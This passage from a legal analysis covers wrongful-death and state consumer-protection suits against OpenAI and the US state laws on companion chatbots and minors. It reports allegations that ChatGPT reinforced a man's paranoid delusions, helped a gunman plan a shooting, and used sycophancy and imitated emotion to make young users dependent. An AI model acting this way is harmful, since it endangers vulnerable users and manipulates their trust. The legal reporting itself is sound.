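The lawyers also link *Garcia* to the ChatGPT suits, though more clearly to the later ones than to *Raine*. The Raines' amended complaint lists only lawyers from Edelson PC, but Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which together brought *Garcia*, filed seven other suits against OpenAI in November 2025.

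### The coordinated proceeding

Those two groups and the Lanier Law Firm asked California's courts to put their seven suits and *Raine* before one judge in a coordinated proceeding. Each plaintiff would keep a separate case, but the judge would handle shared evidence and legal questions together. The lawyers argued that chatbot litigation had "a paucity of appellate authority" and that separate judges might contradict one another.

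OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued over the killing of a Connecticut woman by her son. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, which lists twelve cases from four counties. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 after the hearing, but the judge declined to include one more case because he had no sign that its lawyers had given proper notice.

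The proceeding, known as JCCP 5431, ended *Raine*'s head start over the other cases. Judge Murphy paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over, and in the meantime he barred the parties from litigating challenges to the complaints. By August the cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, who appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), he warned that he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. MLex also listed Microsoft as a defendant, which could raise the question of a partner's liability, as Garcia's claims against Google did.

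New plaintiffs kept arriving:

- **Paul Hebert**, the founder of a group called the AI Recovery Collective, sued in May 2026. He alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide that it received in 2025, according to Tech Observer.
- **Michael Lines** sued in June. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the Raines' four product claims and adds one for negligent undertaking, which covers carelessness in a task that a company has taken on.
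- **The family of Mathias Habib**, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued in October. They allege that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed that suit with the Social Media Victims Law Center and expects it to join the coordinated cases, along with suits by two adults who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis.

As of early December 2026, there was no reported ruling on whether the coordinated claims are legally sufficient and no reported trial date. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December, said the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

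### Two cases in federal court

The Connecticut killing also led to a federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His estate sued over his death, separately from the state case over his mother's, and alleges that the chatbot reinforced his belief that family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him.

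OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of the state case, citing the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Judge Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. For instance, a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and violence towards others. He also wrote that OpenAI had "repeatedly" misstated the law by suggesting that federal courts must defer.

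Judge Seeborg's ruling allows a second court to decide whether ChatGPT is a product and whether its output is protected speech, two questions he did not decide. That court might rule before Judge Schulman does and reach a different answer. The plaintiffs who sought coordination had hoped to avoid that, but a California state court can't control a federal one.

In the other federal case, in Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported the company's argument that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*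 reported her response that free speech does not protect the company's conduct. The judge had not ruled on the motion when she responded.

### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a state court in Highlands County, accuses them of violating the state's deceptive trade practices law and creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to the community at large. It contrasts OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's alleged behaviour. OpenAI had assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and had promoted it for jobs including managing healthcare and running a 2,000-acre farm. The state says these advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make things up.

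Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but the suits share lawyers and much of their text. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. The states' examples include the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

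A false-advertising claim has two advantages over a product-liability claim. First, deceptive-practices laws generally cover services as well as goods, so a state can win without showing that ChatGPT is a product. Second, the statements at issue come from OpenAI's marketing staff and executives, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, so a judge could rule for a state without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech.

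Garcia's deceptive-practices claim, under the same Florida law, lacked much of the second advantage because she relied on what the characters wrote. The states can use harmful chats as evidence that OpenAI's promises were false, without asking a court to penalize OpenAI for the chats themselves.

This approach has limits. "Safety is core to our mission" is probably too vague to be proved false, though a specific statement about how parental controls work can be tested. The states also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make users dependent. That accusation, like much of Florida's nuisance claim, challenges the model's design. If a state asked a judge to order changes in what ChatGPT writes, OpenAI would again have a First Amendment argument. Even if a state won, a bereaved family might not receive any money, because penalties usually go to the state.

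The states' suits are against OpenAI, but Character Technologies' bankruptcy would not stop a state from suing that company too. Bankruptcy's automatic halt on lawsuits does not apply to governments enforcing consumer-protection laws, although a state would have to seek payment of any penalty through the bankruptcy court.

### Who has relied on the May 2025 order

The later complaints resemble Garcia's, and her lawyers filed many of them. They had written the first complaint seven months before Judge Conway's order and would probably have reused their theories without it, although surviving the motion to dismiss must have encouraged them and other firms.

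Their request for coordination mentions the Character.AI suit as background but does not list *Garcia* in its table of authorities, which is unsurprising in a document about procedure. According to National Law Review, OpenAI's filings in the coordinated cases describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service". This is close to the argument that Character Technologies made and largely lost, and it shows that OpenAI intends to contest the point again in California.

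Commentators have cited the order directly, but not always accurately. National Law Review gives its full citation and correctly reports that the judge left the speech question open. Bloomberg Government incorrectly reported, on the day the Raines sued, that she had "rejected" the First Amendment argument.

Judges in the OpenAI cases have had little occasion to adopt or reject her reasoning. Judge Murphy's order cites only California's rules on coordination, Judge Schulman was choosing lawyers, and Judge Seeborg was deciding whether to wait for another court, so none of them had to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

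The Florida State University case is a much better test because it is in federal court in Florida, whose law Judge Conway applied. Under her reading of that law, a general and foreseeable risk is enough to create a duty of care, so a judge who follows her could find that OpenAI had a duty even if it knew nothing about this gunman. The widow would still have to show that ChatGPT's design caused her husband's death, which is harder than it was for Garcia because another person's crime came between the chatbot and the harm.

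## State laws on companion chatbots and minors

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, before any appeals court had decided whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech. Legislators could act without those answers because a statute can impose duties directly on a chatbot's operator. State definitions differ, but a companion chatbot is broadly one built or used for a continuing personal or emotional relationship.

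### What SB 243 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several conversations, and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, regardless of how its maker markets it. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help; video-game characters that cannot discuss subjects like self-harm; and simple voice assistants.

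Trade groups complained that the definition would cover general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, and legislative staff replied that it should. Their analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), mentions a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT. The word "only" in the exclusion supports the staff's reading, since people use ChatGPT for company as well as for work. People will still dispute borderline cases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* gives the example of repeated customer interactions, which may or may not count as "sustained".

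Operators owe some duties to every user. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must display a clear notice that it is not human. The operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol on its website.

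For users it knows are minors, the operator must also disclose that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating" that the minor should engage in sexual conduct. This last duty does not cover all sexual content. Garcia alleged sexual conversations in text, and a text role-play can be explicit without directly telling a child to do anything.

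The word "knows" is another weak point, because an operator benefits from not finding out a user's age. A separate California law, AB 1043, should reduce the problem from 2027. Parents will be able to set a child's phone or computer to send apps the child's age bracket, and the law will treat a developer that receives this signal as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores it.

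SB 243 was stricter two months before it passed. Legislators dropped or narrowed several duties to which the industry had objected:

| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start and every three hours | All users if they might be misled; known minors every three hours |
| Tactics that encourage more use | Operators must take reasonable steps to prevent them | No such duty |
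| Yearly report to the state's suicide prevention office | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to crisis services, plus its protocols |
| Independent audits | Regular | None |
| Right to sue | At least $1,000 per violation | Unchanged |

The change to the reports, which begin in July 2027, could matter in court. A count of how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide would have been useful evidence for a family alleging a defective design, while a count of referrals tends to make the operator look careful.

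### What the statute changes in a lawsuit

SB 243 creates a private right of action, so anyone injured by a violation can sue without waiting for the state. They can seek a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

If a companion app has no protocol for responding to a user who mentions suicide, a bereaved parent could use the reasoning of the May 2025 order to argue that the omission is a design defect, much as Garcia argued about the missing age check. The parent would have to persuade a court that the app is a product and that the omission made it defective. Under SB 243, an operator without such a protocol breaks the law every time it lets the chatbot talk to a user. To sue under that law, the parent would need to prove that the app is a companion chatbot, that the operator had no protocol, and that the violation caused an injury.

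Causation would still be hard to prove, and the statute helps plaintiffs less when an operator has a protocol that works badly. OpenAI's defence in *Raine* relies on ChatGPT's referrals to sources of help, and a referral is the only step that SB 243 spells out. A family in the Raines' position could answer that the protocol must be "for preventing the production" of suicide content, which referrals alone do not achieve. Neither the Raines nor Garcia could rely on SB 243, because their sons died before it took effect.

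The text also does not explain how to count violations. A thousand dollars is small compared with the damages for a death, but the total could grow quickly if each conversation is a separate violation. The law firm Orrick's guide for businesses, *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), lists class actions among the risks of the new state laws.

Another California law passed in 2025, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to all kinds of AI, and it blocks a defence that developers might otherwise have based on the unpredictability of language models. The law does not make anyone liable by itself. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else, so OpenAI could still argue that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT.

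### The veto of AB 1064 and what followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or illegal activity, or of engaging in sexual exchanges with a child.

In his veto message, reprinted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), Newsom called such interactions "abhorrent" but feared that the bill would "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on chatbots for minors. He argued that adolescents must learn to use AI safely and cannot do so if the state keeps it from them. His fear was reasonable, because a determined user can get a language model to write almost anything, and few developers could promise that their models were incapable of harmful replies.

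Industry groups had asked for the veto in a letter, CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025), which objected to "vague and ambiguous definitions" and to the bill's standard for what a company should know. The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

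In early 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. Child-safety and civil society groups objected to the measure and to how the two had drafted it, and the effort was halted. Legislators then based a new bill, SB 1119, on the measure's framework. The state Senate passed it 39–0 in May, and Newsom signed the law, which is named after Adam Raine, on 10 September.

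Adam's Law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to have safety plans and to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Companies that fail to act can face liability.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a June draft of the bill that would have set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change. Operators would have had to tell a parent with a linked account within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk, and stop the chatbot from claiming to be human or flattering children excessively. A child who suffered actual harm could have sued for punitive damages, which SB 243 does not provide. Legislators amended the bill twice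 more in August, so the final law may differ on these points.

OpenAI supported the law. Parsons (2026) writes in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* that one reason large companies accept such rules is that safety controls cost money and they want their competitors to pay for them too.

### New York and the other states

New York passed a companion chatbot law before California did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it with the state budget in May 2025, and it took effect that November. Like SB 243, it requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. But it requires operators to remind all users, including adults, every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

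New York and California also define a companion differently. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. The developer of a general assistant can argue that its product does not ask such questions unprompted, so it has a better chance of falling outside New York's definition than California's.

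Only New York's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Families in New York can't sue under the statute, so they have to rely on ordinary tort law, where they face the same uncertainty as in Garcia about whether a chatbot is a product and whether its output is speech. However, the attorney general can act against an operator that has no protocol before anyone is hurt.

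Twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws in 2026 by August, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states in June, but that count includes California and New York, which both acted in 2025. Early adopters included Republican-led Idaho and Nebraska and Democratic-led Oregon and Washington. Arizona's legislature also passed a bill, but the governor vetoed it (Public Citizen, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*).

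All of the 2026 laws that MultiState counted require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Some require a reminder every three hours for everyone, while others require one every hour for minors. The hourly reminders protect children more closely but work only if the operator can tell which users are minors.

Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses much of California's definition. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that the law could cover a company just for building a friendly chatbot to promote its brand. The law also lets individuals sue, in the same way as an earlier Washington law on health data. That law works through the state's Consumer Protection Act, which compensates injuries to business or property but not personal injuries. If courts read the chatbot law the same way, a bereaved family could recover much less under it than under SB 243.

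Connecticut's law is stricter about detection, and since October 2026 has required operators to make reasonable efforts to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*. New Hampshire instead extended its child endangerment law to chatbots that encourage self-harm, violence, drug use or sexual conduct, a change that took effect in January, according to the ABA Journal. New Hampshire's law concerns what a chatbot does to a child, so a prosecutor has less need to argue over whether the chatbot counts as a companion.

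### What moved legislators

Sewell Setzer's death influenced SB 243, but there is no sign that Judge Conway's order did. The bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, wrote that the death of "a teenager in Florida" had shown how dangerous the technology could be for children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* shows that the right to sue for $1,000 was already in the bill by early May 2025, two weeks before the order. The Assembly committee's analysis that July retold Sewell's story at length from press reports of Garcia's suit but did not mention that a judge had let the suit go forward.

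Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee about her son on 16 September 2025, at a hearing where Matthew Raine also testified. California's legislators had already passed SB 243, so the testimony could not have influenced their votes.

Families were more visibly involved in Adam's Law. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla said the legislation's authors had worked "side by side with families", and published a statement of thanks from Adam's parents. In a release from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), Wicks cited stories she had heard from parents, and her co-author Rebecca Bauer-Kahan called Adam's death "not an edge case" but a warning.

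The order appears in the record of Adam's Law as legal support for the bill, not as a motive for it. In July 2026, the Assembly committee's staff cited it to argue that the bill was constitutional, writing that the judge had "rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense". This overstates the order, which left the speech question open. The staff acknowledged that the law was unsettled and relied more on academic writing and Justice Barrett's 2024 opinion.

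### A general duty of care and the objections to it

A general duty of care would require operators to take reasonable steps against any foreseeable harm, whereas SB 243 lists particular ones. The argument for it is that an operator can follow a list and still run a dangerous chatbot. SB 243 does not address a model that remembers a child's troubles, agrees with everything he writes and gradually replaces his friends, which is close to what the Raines allege. Judge Conway found a broad duty in Florida's case law, but a judge in another state might not, and a statute would settle whether the duty exists.

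The June draft of Adam's Law came close to imposing such a duty. It would have required operators to assess the risks to children each year and reasonably reduce them, including the risk of severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child". A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called that standard nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in maturity and resilience.

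But TechNet, a trade group in the coalition, also objected to the draft's precise rules. It said a one-hour limit makes little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork, and that operators should fit their precautions to the risks they find. This is a good argument against the time limit, and it also supports a general duty. Such a duty would give companies flexibility, but they would have to accept some uncertainty about what a court will later call reasonable.

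The free-speech objection is weakest against required notices. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff reasoned that a state can generally require a business to disclose plain facts that prevent confusion, such as the fact that a user is talking to an AI. They did not analyse the bill's limits on what a chatbot may write, which are harder to defend. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the ban on excessive flattery was too vague to follow and would invite censorship. The Assembly staff answered that the bill mostly targets content that a human adult would be liable for saying to a child. That answer covers sexual solicitation but not flattery, since an adult is not normally liable for flattering a teenager.

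These laws can also have drawbacks for young people. Assembly staff quoted research finding that companion chatbots comfort some users during stress or loss, or when they have little human support. Alerts to parents could save lives, but they could also discourage a child from confiding at all, especially if the trouble is at home. Any rule that applies only to minors also pressures operators to check everyone's age, which TechNet's coalition called intrusive and costly.

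### Court challenges and federal pre-emption

The industry's best-known court challenges have targeted social media laws. On 13 November 2026 the trade association NetChoice sued New York over a law that requires warnings on social media sites. Foster (2026) calls the warnings "state-scripted" in *NetChoice Sues New York*. A ruling for NetChoice would not necessarily endanger the chatbot notices, because a warning about social media's effects is easier to dispute than a statement that a chatbot is not human. Parsons, a privacy lawyer, expected First Amendment suits if states passed more restrictive AI laws.

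Anyone challenging a companion chatbot law in California would face a 2026 decision on the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which regulates online services that children are likely to use. The federal appeals court for California refused to strike down the whole law as a restriction on content, although parts of it remain blocked, partly for vagueness. Under the same approach, SB 243's crisis protocol would be easier to defend than a ban on flattery.

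The federal government could also limit what states do. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so blocking one would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. The order also told officials to draft a pre-emption bill for Congress that would exempt child-safety laws, which gives companion chatbot laws some protection, at least where they concern minors. In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would ban AI companions for minors. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 to avoid such a ban.
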